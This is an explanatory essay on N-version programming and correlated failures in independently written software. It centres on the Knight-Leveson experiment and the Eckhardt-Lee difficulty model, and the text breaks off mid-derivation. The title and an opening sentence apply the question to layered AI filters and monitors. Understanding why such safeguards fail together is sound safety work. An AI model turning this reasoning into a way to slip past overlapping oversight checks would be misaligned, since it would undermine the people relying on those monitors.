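# Why independently developed software versions fail together, and whether AI safeguards do too

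## Why were several versions of a program expected to be safer than one?

N-version programming is a method of building reliable software. Several teams, working independently, each write a program to the same specification, the document that sets out what the program must do. A computer runs all the programs on the same data and compares their results. If one program gives a wrong answer and the others give the right one, the system still works. Engineers have used the method in aircraft controls and railway signalling, where a wrong output can kill people. Developers of AI systems similarly surround a model with several filters and monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

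How much the method improves safety depends on how often the programs fail together. Its early advocates expected this to be very rare, largely by analogy with hardware.

### Redundancy in hardware

Electronic components break at unpredictable times. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed compensating for this by building three copies of a unit, running them side by side and taking the majority output. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated how much this could improve the reliability of a digital computer. If R is the probability that one module works throughout its mission, then all three work with probability R³, and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). The system works in either case, so its reliability is the sum, 3R² − 2R³. This calculation requires that the modules fail independently, which Lyons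 and Vanderkulk explicitly assumed. They also assumed at first that the voting circuit never fails.

Under this formula, triplication improves reliability only if R is above 0.5, and below 0.5 it does harm. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that must run for as long as its mean time to failure, which it does with a probability of only 0.37. Triplicating the whole machine would lower this to about 0.31. Dividing it into 60 modules (67 if the voting circuits are slightly imperfect) and triplicating each one, with a vote between stages, would raise it to 0.95. They therefore recommended redundancy as a supplement to reliable components and simple design, not a replacement for them.

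The guidance computer of the Saturn V moon rocket used this scheme. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, the computer had seven modules with voted outputs, and a separate circuit signalled the ground whenever a voter's inputs differed. The signal mattered most before launch because voting masks a failed channel. If one of three channels has failed before the start, the trio is less reliable than a single channel, because a failure in either of the other two spoils the vote.

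Independence is a fair approximation for parts that wear out, since a weak solder joint in one module does not affect its neighbour. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) remark in *Modelling software design diversity* that complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson cited an aircraft crash in which one mode of vibration had damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system.

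### From copies to versions

Three copies of a program offer no such protection against the programmer's mistakes, because every copy contains them. The programs have to be different. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), started from this idea when he began work on the problem in early 1975, with majority-voted hardware as his model. He recalls in *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) that he first called the process "redundant programming". By 1977, when he and Liming Chen published an account of it, the name was N-version programming, where N is the number of programs.

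Avizienis and Chen defined N-version programming as the independent generation of two or more functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification. "Independent" meant that the individuals or groups writing the programs did not interact. They were also to use different algorithms, languages and tools wherever practical. The method rested on what Avizienis and Chen called a fundamental conjecture, that independent programming would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more programs.

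Avizienis traces the idea to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner advised having separate and independent "computers" carry out the same computation, preferably by different methods. Babbage wrote in 1837 that one could arrange a complicated formula in two distinct ways, run both, and be "quite secure" of the results if they agreed. That claim is too strong because the results also agree when both are wrong in the same way, which is the difficulty with N-version programming.

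The UCLA group tried to keep its programming teams from making related mistakes. It barred the teams from talking to one another. They sent their questions in writing to a coordinating team, which kept the correspondence so that it could later search for what Avizienis calls "fault leaks", such as a casual conversation, a flawed manual or a compiler that all the teams shared. The specification needed the most care, because an ambiguity or omission there could lead separate teams into related mistakes. It was supposed to state what the program must do and leave the teams as free as possible to decide how to do it.

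Another technique, the recovery block, came out of Brian Randell's research at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne. The computer runs one program, applies an acceptance test to the result, and runs a second program only if the result fails. There is no vote, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that the main question for all such defences is how likely the defensive code is to fail when the main program fails.

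### Versions, inputs, faults and failures

A *version* is one of several programs that teams have written separately to the same specification. An *input* is one case that the program must handle. Reliability engineers also call an input a "demand", particularly for safety systems that act only when something else has gone wrong. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, one input may be a series of temperature, pressure and flow-rate readings taken at regular intervals as an emergency develops.

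A *fault* is a mistake in the program text, and a *failure* is a wrong result on a particular input, caused by a fault. A program can contain a fault for years without failing if the inputs that would expose it never occur. The *usage profile*, Q, gives the probability of each input in operation. A program's probability of failure is the sum of Q(x) over all inputs x on which it fails. The same program can therefore be reliable in one installation and unreliable in another, because its reliability depends on how it is used.

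A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. The faults that cause it need not be similar. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports coincident failures from faults that seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

The wrong outputs do not have to match either, although this has been disputed. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected that an N-version system produces a wrong result only when the coincident errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no result when one is required has also failed. Both points have merit, depending on the application. If two of three versions give different wrong answers, there is no majority, and a computer that must keep an aircraft under control has no agreed answer to act on. A railway, however,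 can stop its trains. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for points and signals in the Gothenburg area and switched the signals to red whenever the two disagreed, so only matching errors were dangerous.

### The sums under independence

Two versions show *independent failure* if the chance that both fail equals the product of their separate chances of failing. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000, so p = 0.001.

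A *one-out-of-two system* fails only when both versions fail. A reactor protection system can work like this if either version alone can shut the reactor down. If each version fails with probability p = 0.001 and the failures are independent, the pair fails with probability p² = 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so it is a thousand times less likely to fail than a single version.

A *majority vote* among three versions fails when at least two of them fail on the same input. There are three ways to choose the two that fail, so the probability of exactly two failures is 3p²(1 − p). The probability of three failures is p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³, which is also what you get by replacing R with 1 − p in Lyons and Vanderkulk's formula and subtracting the result from one. For p = 0.001, the vote fails with probability 0.000002998, or about three in a million, which is about 334 times less often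 than a single version.

| Failure probability of one version | One-out-of-two system | Two-out-of-three majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000298 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002998 |

If versions fail independently, adding more of them makes system failure even less likely. Knight and Leveson describe the failure probability of such an N-version system as proportional, to a first approximation, to the Nth power of p. The probability is exactly pᴺ if the system fails only when every version fails. A majority vote improves more slowly. With five versions, three must fail to defeat the vote, and the leading term of the failure probability is 10p³, or about one in 100 million for p = 0.001.

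### Why the figures were attractive

Some industries require more reliability than anyone can demonstrate by testing a single program. The rules for civil aircraft are usually interpreted as limiting the probability of a catastrophic failure of flight control software to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The original requirement for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was less strict, at one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an assessor must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure probability is no worse than one in 1,000. The number rises to 46,000 for one in 10,000 and, by the same rule, to about 4.6 million for one in a million.

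If versions failed independently, most of this testing would be unnecessary. Two versions that had each passed 4,600 demands would support a claim, at slightly lower confidence, that both fail together on roughly one demand in a million, because the assessor could multiply their failure probabilities.

Debugging one program for longer is a poor substitute for writing several versions, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed first. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one such fault barely changes the program's reliability, and there may be a great many of them.

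By the same reasoning, the individual versions need not be very good. A version that fails once in 100 inputs is ten times worse than one that fails once in 1,000, yet three of the poorer kind under a majority vote would fail only about three times in 10,000 if their failures were independent. In 1984 Avizienis wrote that by combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation testing, "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability". In 1990 he added that buyers could obtain versions from small enterprises in widely scattered places, which would increase competition. According to Knight and Leveson, someone had proposed ordering programs by mail from hobbyists. The hardware engineers had warned against relying on redundancy to make up for poor components, but in this calculation the three poorer versions together fail less often than the single better one.

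Multiple versions were also expected to make testing cheaper. For much real-time software, working out the correct output for each test case is slow and expensive. With two versions, a developer could run a very large number of cases, accept every result on which the versions agreed, and investigate only the disagreements. This saving depends on the same assumption as the other expected benefits, because the procedure misses any case in which both versions give the same wrong answer.

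Airbus used two programs, running on different microprocessors, to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. If their outputs continued to differ, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the flight to continue safely. The system therefore only had to detect a failure, not determine which program was right.

### Why design faults are not like wear

A sound component can wear out, and when it will break is a matter of chance, but a design fault in a program is present from the day someone writes it. A program that has failed on a certain input will fail on that input every time until someone corrects the fault, although some failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as the activity of other programs on the same computer. Engineers call failures caused by design faults "systematic". Littlewood and colleagues explain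 that probability still applies to them because nobody can predict whether the next input will be one on which the program fails.

Writing the program is a second source of chance, because no one knows beforehand which mistakes a team will make. One can therefore treat the finished version as a random draw from all the programs the team might have written.

*Independent development*, in which teams work without communicating, makes each version a separate draw from the programs that could have been written. But whereas three hardware modules each go through their own history of wear, three versions receive the same input at the same moment, and each either handles it correctly or does not. Once the programs exist, the chance that two of them fail together depends only on which inputs they both get wrong and how often those inputs occur.

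If two versions each fail on 1,000 of a million equally likely inputs, their failures are independent only if exactly one input makes both fail. If no input does, the two versions never fail together, which is better than independence. If both fail on the same 1,000 inputs, the second version adds no protection. The rules that keep the teams apart don't guarantee that the versions will have exactly one failure in common.

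Suppose two programmers who have never met each write a program to count the days between two dates. Both believe that every fourth year is a leap year, and neither knows that 1900 was an exception. Both programs will be off by a day on every interval that includes the end of February 1900. If such intervals make up one request in 1,000, and the programs have no other faults, each program fails with probability 0.001. Although the programs were developed independently, they always fail together, so the probability that both fail is also 0.001, rather than the one in a million given by the formula p².

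*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) distinguishes two assumptions behind the method. The weaker one is that teams working independently will produce different faults, which will reduce coincident failures. The much stronger one is that the probability of a joint failure equals the product of the versions' separate failure probabilities. The weaker assumption may be broadly true without justifying this multiplication.

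Knight and Leveson doubted the stronger assumption before they had any data of their own. They argued that people solving a hard intellectual problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone, for instance at boundary conditions, and that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. Theorists later expressed this second idea as a difficulty function, which gives the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on a given input. When Knight and Leveson tested their programs statistically, they rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

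## Did separately written programs fail independently?

Several groups had built multi-version software before 1986, and some had found shared mistakes. John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California at Irvine, cite a UCLA experiment that revealed 21 related faults, and a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. None of this work could show whether the programs failed independently. In two experiments, the researchers had assumed independence and accepted any answer on which both versions agreed. Knight and Leveson therefore designed an experiment mainly to test independence statistically.

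### The launch interceptor experiment

The task was to write part of a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor. It checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, then combines the results according to rules that are also part of the input. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, consisting of a 15-by-15 array, a list of 15 more, and the launch decision.

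The problem came from an aerospace company. The Research Triangle Institute (RTI) in North Carolina had already used it in an experiment with three versions, where ambiguities in the specification caused trouble. Knight and Leveson therefore rewrote the specification before giving it to their own programmers, who were 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Fourteen were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate (one did not return the questionnaire). On average they spent about five hours reading the specification, 16 designing the program and 27 debugging it.

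All the students wrote in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any books, since two companies working separately might also use the same textbook. Students emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone.

Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson generated different cases for each program because a common test would have tended to remove the same faults from every version, and they wanted to study those faults. They also required everyone to use a function they supplied for comparing real numbers to a limited precision. In the RTI experiment, versions had sometimes appeared to fail only because they had done the same arithmetic in a different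 order.

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Each program's results were compared with those of a 28th, the "gold" version. RTI had written the gold version in Fortran and run it on several million test cases before Knight and Leveson had it rewritten in Pascal. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold version's, or if it raised an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occur every ten minutes, a million inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

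The inputs followed a distribution that people at Boeing considered realistic for this application. The Shape of Code blog post *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes a test of recent programs for the same problem, in which changing how the radar points were spread raised some failure rates almost fourfold. The counts below could therefore be different under another distribution.

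### Reliable programs that failed together

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, or on less than 1% of the inputs. On average, a version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. Most of the programs were more reliable than the students who wrote them had estimated. Those estimates ranged from 0.75 to 1.0.

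Two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed. But going by the published counts, about four in five failures occurred on inputs that every other version handled correctly.

Some pairs of versions were far more closely linked than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed on. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 inputs in a million. Versions 6 and 22, by contrast, failed together 15 times, when about 11 would be expected if their failures were independent.

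In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't seem to explain why students made the same mistakes.

### The test of independence

Even independent versions will sometimes fail on the same input. Testing for independence means calculating how many such inputs to expect by chance and comparing that number with the 1,255 observed.

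Let p₁, p₂, …, p₂₇ be the failure probabilities of the 27 versions, estimated from their failures in the million runs. Version 22, for example, has p₂₂ = 0.009656. Knight and Leveson assumed that, before the test, a given program was equally likely to fail on any of the inputs, since the inputs were random and nobody knew where the faults were. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on an input is the product of their success probabilities:

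P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇) ≈ 0.981165

The probability that version 1 fails and all the others succeed is the same product with (1 − p₁) replaced by p₁, or P₀ × p₁/(1 − p₁). Adding the corresponding terms for all 27 versions gives the probability that exactly one fails:

P₁ = P₀ [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)] ≈ 0.018708

What remains is the probability that two or more versions fail:

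P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁ ≈ 0.000127

If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 127 coincident failures in 1,000,000 inputs, a figure Shape of Code also reaches. The observed number was about ten times as large.

Chance alone could not plausibly produce this difference. Under independence, the number K of inputs with a coincident failure follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in repeated independent trials. Its mean is nP_more and its standard deviation is the square root of nP_more(1 − P_more), which here is about 11.3. The test statistic z is the distance of K from its mean, in standard deviations:

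z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more))

If the versions failed independently, z would be approximately standard normal and would exceed 2.33 only about 1% of the time. Knight and Leveson reported z = 100.51. (That value corresponds to an expected count of about 126. The failure counts in their table give 127 and a z of about 100.2, a difference too small to matter.) They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which greatly understates how badly the independence model fits. The normal approximation can be poor when failures are very rare, but Shape of Code notes that the gap here is so large that a more exact test would not change the conclusion.

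Separating the inputs by how many versions failed shows an even greater contrast. The expected numbers in this table follow from the same 27 failure probabilities.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 73 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 32 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | 12 | below 0.001 |
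| 8 | 2 | below 0.001 |

Exactly two versions failed on the same input about four times as often as independence predicts. Three or more should have failed together on fewer than one input in the whole experiment, but they did so on 704.

### The mistakes behind the failures

The statistical test used only the programs' behaviour, but Knight and Leveson also looked for the causes of the failures and found 45 faults in the code. The number of faults in a version was a poor guide to how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

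Faults found in only one version tended to be familiar mistakes. One programmer wrote a function that, along one path, never assigned a value to its result. The function then returned whatever was already in that memory location, which was only sometimes acceptable. No compiler used in the experiment checked for this, and the version failed 607 times as a result. Another programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, so a calculation used the x-value of one point with the y-value of another. That version passed 200 acceptance tests, but the mistake then caused 1,297 failures.

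The shared faults were more obscure. In one, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. This is mathematically sound, because a larger angle has a smaller cosine between 0 and 180 degrees. But it can go wrong on a computer, because the cosine hardly changes near either end of that range, and a comparison of limited precision may treat two different angles as equal. For example, an angle of 0.001 radians differs from zero by 0.001, but its cosine differs from the cosine of zero by only 0.0000005. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Programmers can therefore make the same mistake without their programs often failing together.

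Another shared fault had the opposite result. The program must decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way is to check the angle they form at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is zero when that point is at the end and 180 degrees when it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting versions failed 231 times and another only 37 times, because their algorithms used the faulty check differently. But the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs, so using it as a backup for the second would not have helped there.

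Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures of all the versions to the faults that caused them. Some of the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested, as Knight and Leveson had suspected, that parts of the problem were simply harder than others. Other failures were statistically correlated even though the logical errors behind them were apparently different. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that certain special cases among the inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution, so programs with errors in different calculations may fail on the same input. They also judged that minor changes in how the teams worked would do little to prevent these failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), who repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*,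 summarize the 1990 analysis as finding that a few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, accounted for most of the coincident failures.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, describes how Knight and Paul Ammann mapped some of these faults. They held most of an input fixed, varied two coordinates across a grid, and marked where a faulty program gave the wrong answer. The wrong answers formed solid patches, with no correct answers inside them at the resolution of the grid. Two versions fail together wherever their patches overlap. The patches differed so much in size that Ammann and Knight could use grid points 0.2 apart for one fault but needed a spacing of 0.000001 for another. A set of 200 random tests can easily miss a small patch.

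Testing may partly explain the high proportion of shared faults. Knight and Leveson hypothesized that compilers and tests catch ordinary slips, which tend to be unique to one programmer, and leave misunderstandings that several programmers share. If so, more thorough testing would improve each version but could also make the remaining failures more alike.

### Was the gold program a fair judge?

The experiment counted every disagreement with the gold version as a failure. Odyssey Research Associates (ORA), a company that worked on proving programs correct, questioned this after trying to verify a different program for the same problem, written at Syracuse University. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) explains that a yes-or-no answer calculated from real numbers can depend on rounding. One launch condition depends on whether two points are more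 than a certain distance apart. If the true distance is almost exactly at the limit, two correct programs can give different answers. If the gold version uses one valid formula and several students' programs use another, those programs will disagree with the gold version on the same borderline inputs and appear to fail together, although none of them is wrong.

ORA also disputed that comparing cosines was a fault. A program usually has to calculate the cosine first to find the angle, so ORA did not see why converting the cosine into an angle should make the comparison more accurate.

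The objection has some force. Knight and Leveson had supplied the comparison function to deal with rounding, but it could not solve the problem completely. They and Susan Brilliant later proved in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989) that when versions compare the results of finite-precision calculations, nobody can guarantee that the versions will reach consistent results.

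It is unlikely to explain the main finding, however. The disputed cosine fault accounts for only eight coincident failures, and overlooking the 180-degree case is a mistake in geometry that better arithmetic would not correct. Roughly nine in ten of the 1,255 inputs would have to be borderline cases to bring the total down to what independence predicts. ORA had not examined the 27 programs, so it had no count of such cases. It also thought that real faults are probably often correlated, because many programmers would choose the same unsuitable formula. It recommended that future studies use a problem without numerical calculation.

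### The dispute with the proponents of N-version programming

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment in papers and talks. Nearly five years after the results first appeared, Knight and Leveson published a reply that quoted each criticism and answered it.

Much of the criticism concerned how the students had worked. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and argued that applying the UCLA method rigorously would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph doubted that the study had used N-version programming at all. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition of it. They had kept the programmers apart as UCLA had, and some of theirs were also 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. Their programs also failed less often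 than those in Kelly's earlier UCLA experiment, at an average rate of 0.0007 against 0.27, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that Kelly's test inputs may have been unusually hard.

The use of students is a limitation, and Knight and Leveson admitted that professionals might have produced somewhat different results. But the UCLA programmers were students too. Avizienis pointed out that his had worked in pairs, for pay, during a summer without classes. Knight and Leveson could not see why this would make people less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, and they thought students' errors might even be more varied than professionals'. They had little evidence on the effect of experience, but what they had did not support the critics. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, yet his program had faults whose failures correlated with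 those in the program of a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

The critics also said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not have been enough for such software, but the students had already tested their own programs, and the acceptance test served only to exclude versions unsuitable for the experiment. More testing might not have removed the shared faults. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found, in a study of eight versions, that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this plausible because the people who design tests may overlook the same cases as the people who write the programs.

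Critics also complained that the programs were too small. The specification was six pages long, and one student met it in 327 lines. UCLA's later flight-control study, with six versions in six languages, had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson considered both experiments small by the standards of industry, where a medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. They had acknowledged in 1986 that their result applied only to small pieces of a large system, because many faults arise where components connect.

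Knight and Leveson answered the criticism of their specification by criticizing the one used at UCLA. Theirs was short because they had left out how to solve the problem, to give the programmers the greatest freedom to differ. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, and it required the programs to exchange internal values so that a failed version could recover. Knight and Leveson thought this made the UCLA versions nearly identical in design. It also makes the two studies hard to compare.

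The evidence is less favourable to Knight and Leveson's claim that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or deficiency in the specification. ORA found that the specification did not say enough about points that nearly coincide. For example, one condition depends on how far a point lies from the line through two others, with a separate rule if those two are identical. If they are merely very close together, a tiny change in their positions can greatly change the line's direction and alter the answer completely. This may have caused some shared failures, but they would be no less of a problem for a system whose versions all follow one specification.

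Finally, the critics claimed that their own experiments had given different results. In the flight-control study, Avizienis and Lyu reported only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance, and one more among the 11 found afterwards. Knight and Leveson replied that a test of independence must measure how often versions fail on the same input, not count identical faults, and that they could find no such analysis in the UCLA papers. They pointed to a NASA study in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to the one used in the flight-control study. The NASA study's researchers, who included Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence. This is a stronger answer than any of the arguments about method, because it came from a different set of programs and one of the critics worked on it.

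The critics had also objected to treating all 241 outputs as a single result, so that one wrong value made the whole result count as a failure. When the researchers applied the voting to each value separately, the results were identical.

### What Knight and Leveson did not claim

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used, and wrote that they did not know whether it would extend to other programs. They found that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, but they did not say that it does not work. They suggested that more versions might still reach a required reliability if engineers used a model that allowed for coincident failures. Les Hatton later used their results to estimate how much redundancy still helps.

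Knight and Leveson advised deferring the use of N-version programming in crucial systems until more evidence was available. Their reply quoted this advice as applying to systems whose reliability analysis had assumed independent failures. They added that the method would not be their first choice for improving safety, and that nobody had shown it could guarantee the reliability required of critical aircraft systems. Their experiment did not compare it with spending the same money on better testing or formal verification. Of the university experiments they knew of, only Shimeall and Leveson's had tried to compare it with the alternatives.

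## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone who tries to solve it. The year before they published their experiment, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that if some inputs are harder than others, programs written in complete isolation will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

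Avizienis and two colleagues had already tried to correct the independence calculation in a 1980 model, which included a single number for the correlation between versions. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number was enough, because the chance that versions fail together probably varies from input to input. They instead used a function that has a value for every input.

### Possible programs and difficult inputs

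Eckhardt and Lee model the development of a version as a random draw from a population of possible programs, some of which a team is more likely to write than others. The population can be the programs that an actual group of programmers would write, or those that would result from running the same project many times.

Let P(π) be the probability that a team writes program π, and let v(π, x) equal 1 if that program fails on input x and 0 if it does not. The difficulty of x is the probability that a version drawn at random fails on it:

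θ(x) = Σ P(π) v(π, x), summed over all programs π

If θ(x) = 0.6, six in ten versions drawn this way would fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity function, but it is now usually called the difficulty function.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the definition with a toy problem that has only five inputs and four possible programs.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
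| Probability of the input, Q(x) | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | works | fails | works | fails | works |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | works | works | works | works | fails |
| Difficulty, θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

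Programs 2 and 3 fail on x₃, for example, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Real software has far too many inputs and possible programs to list in such a table.

The probability that a randomly drawn version fails on a randomly drawn input is the average difficulty, weighted by the usage profile:

p = Σ Q(x) θ(x)

In the toy problem, p = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058.

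### Why isolated teams still fail together

Suppose that two teams each write a version without communicating. In the model, their versions are two separate draws from the population. On any one input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), and learning that one has failed gives no information about the other, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². This is a strong interpretation of independent development, and Littlewood and colleagues remark that advocates of the method might regard it as an ideal that no project could reach.

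In operation, however, nobody knows which input will come next. The chance that both versions fail on it is the average of θ(x)² over the usage profile:

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)²

For the failures to be independent, this would have to equal p², the square of the average difficulty. The difference between the two is the variance of θ, which measures how widely difficulty spreads around its average:

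Var(θ) = Σ Q(x) (θ(x) − p)²

= Σ Q(x) θ(x)² − 2p Σ Q(x) θ(x) + p² Σ Q(x)

= Σ Q(x) θ(x)² − p²

The last step uses the facts that Σ Q(x) θ(x) = p and that the probabilities Q(x) add up to 1. Rearranging gives the main result:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, so when two isolated teams draw their versions from the same population, the probability that both versions fail is, on average, at least p², the value under independence. In the toy problem, both versions fail with probability 0.0037, which is 110 times the p² of 0.0000336.

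The variance is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that can occur, so two randomly drawn versions fail independently only if all those inputs are equally difficult. Conversely, if θ is a constant c, the chance that any number n of versions all fail is cⁿ, the product of their separate chances. Eckhardt and Lee thought it unreasonable to expect constant difficulty in most applications. If every possible program works on most inputs and a few programs fail on some of the rest, difficulty varies and the failures cannot be independent.

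Whether separately written programs fail independently depends on whether all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee illustrated with coins. Suppose two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, and the extra 0.01 is the variance of the two values 0.4 and 0.6.

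Neither coin affects the other. But if you don't know the condition, seeing one coin land tails makes the condition that favours tails more likely. This raises the chance that the other coin also landed tails from 0.5 to 0.52. In the same way, when one version fails, the input is probably one of the harder ones, so the other version is more likely to have failed too.

### How much difference does the variance make?

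Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they made up several distributions of difficulty and calculated the consequences. In the one they considered reasonable for real applications, no program fails on 98.977% of the inputs. On each of the rest, between 1% and 10% of the possible programs fail, and harder inputs are rarer. The table below shows how often one version and a pair of versions would fail in a million inputs.

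| Difficulty θ | Inputs per million | Failures of one version | Joint failures of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989,770 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 5,120 | 51.2 | 0.512 |
| 0.02 | 2,560 | 51.2 | 1.024 |
| 0.03 | 1,280 | 38.4 | 1.152 |
| 0.04 | 640 | 25.6 | 1.024 |
| 0.05 | 320 | 16.0 | 0.800 |
| 0.06 | 160 | 9.6 | 0.576 |
| 0.07 | 80 | 5.6 | 0.392 |
| 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 | 0.256 |
| 0.09 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.162 |
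| 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 203.6 | 5.998 |

The third column is the number of inputs multiplied by θ, and the fourth is the same number multiplied by θ². An average version fails with probability 2.04 × 10⁻⁴, and two versions fail together with probability 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. If they failed independently, the joint probability would be p² = 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 145 times lower. Almost all of the joint failures therefore come from the variance in θ, even though no input in this population causes more than one program in ten to fail.

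Dividing the probability that both versions fail by the probability that one does gives the chance that the second fails once the first has:

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = p + Var(θ)/p

When one version fails on an input, the probability that a second version also fails on it is about 3% here, whereas under independence it would be 0.02%. The harder inputs cause a disproportionate share of the joint failures. Only 630 inputs in a million have a difficulty of 0.05 or more, but they cause 18% of a single version's failures and 38% of the joint failures.

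In this example, the pair fails about 34 times less often than one version, so adding a second version still helps a lot. But an engineer who assumed independence would expect the pair to fail about 4,900 times less often.

Better programmers would not necessarily make the versions' failures more independent. If θ fell by half on every input, a single version would fail half as often and a pair would fail together a quarter as often. But p², the joint failure rate that independence predicts, would also fall to a quarter, so the pair would still fail together 145 times as often as predicted. If testing removed only the failures on inputs with a difficulty of 0.01, single failures would drop by a quarter and joint failures by less than a tenth, raising the ratio from 145 to 236. This is consistent with Knight and Leveson's hypothesis that testing removes the mistakes unique to one programmer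 and leaves the shared ones.

Eckhardt and Lee warned against treating difficulty as a measure of dependence. In another of their made-up populations, 5% of programs fail on the same rare inputs, which make up one in 100,000, and no program fails on any other input. A version fails on average once in two million inputs, but two versions fail together 100,000 times as often as they would if they failed independently. Even very bad programs could fail independently. If each input caused exactly 40% of the possible programs to fail, two versions would fail together with probability 0.16, as independence predicts.

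### Adding more versions

The same reasoning applies to a majority vote. On an input x, the number of failures among N versions follows a binomial distribution with probability θ(x), and the vote fails if at least m = (N + 1)/2 versions fail. Averaging over the inputs gives the probability that the system fails:

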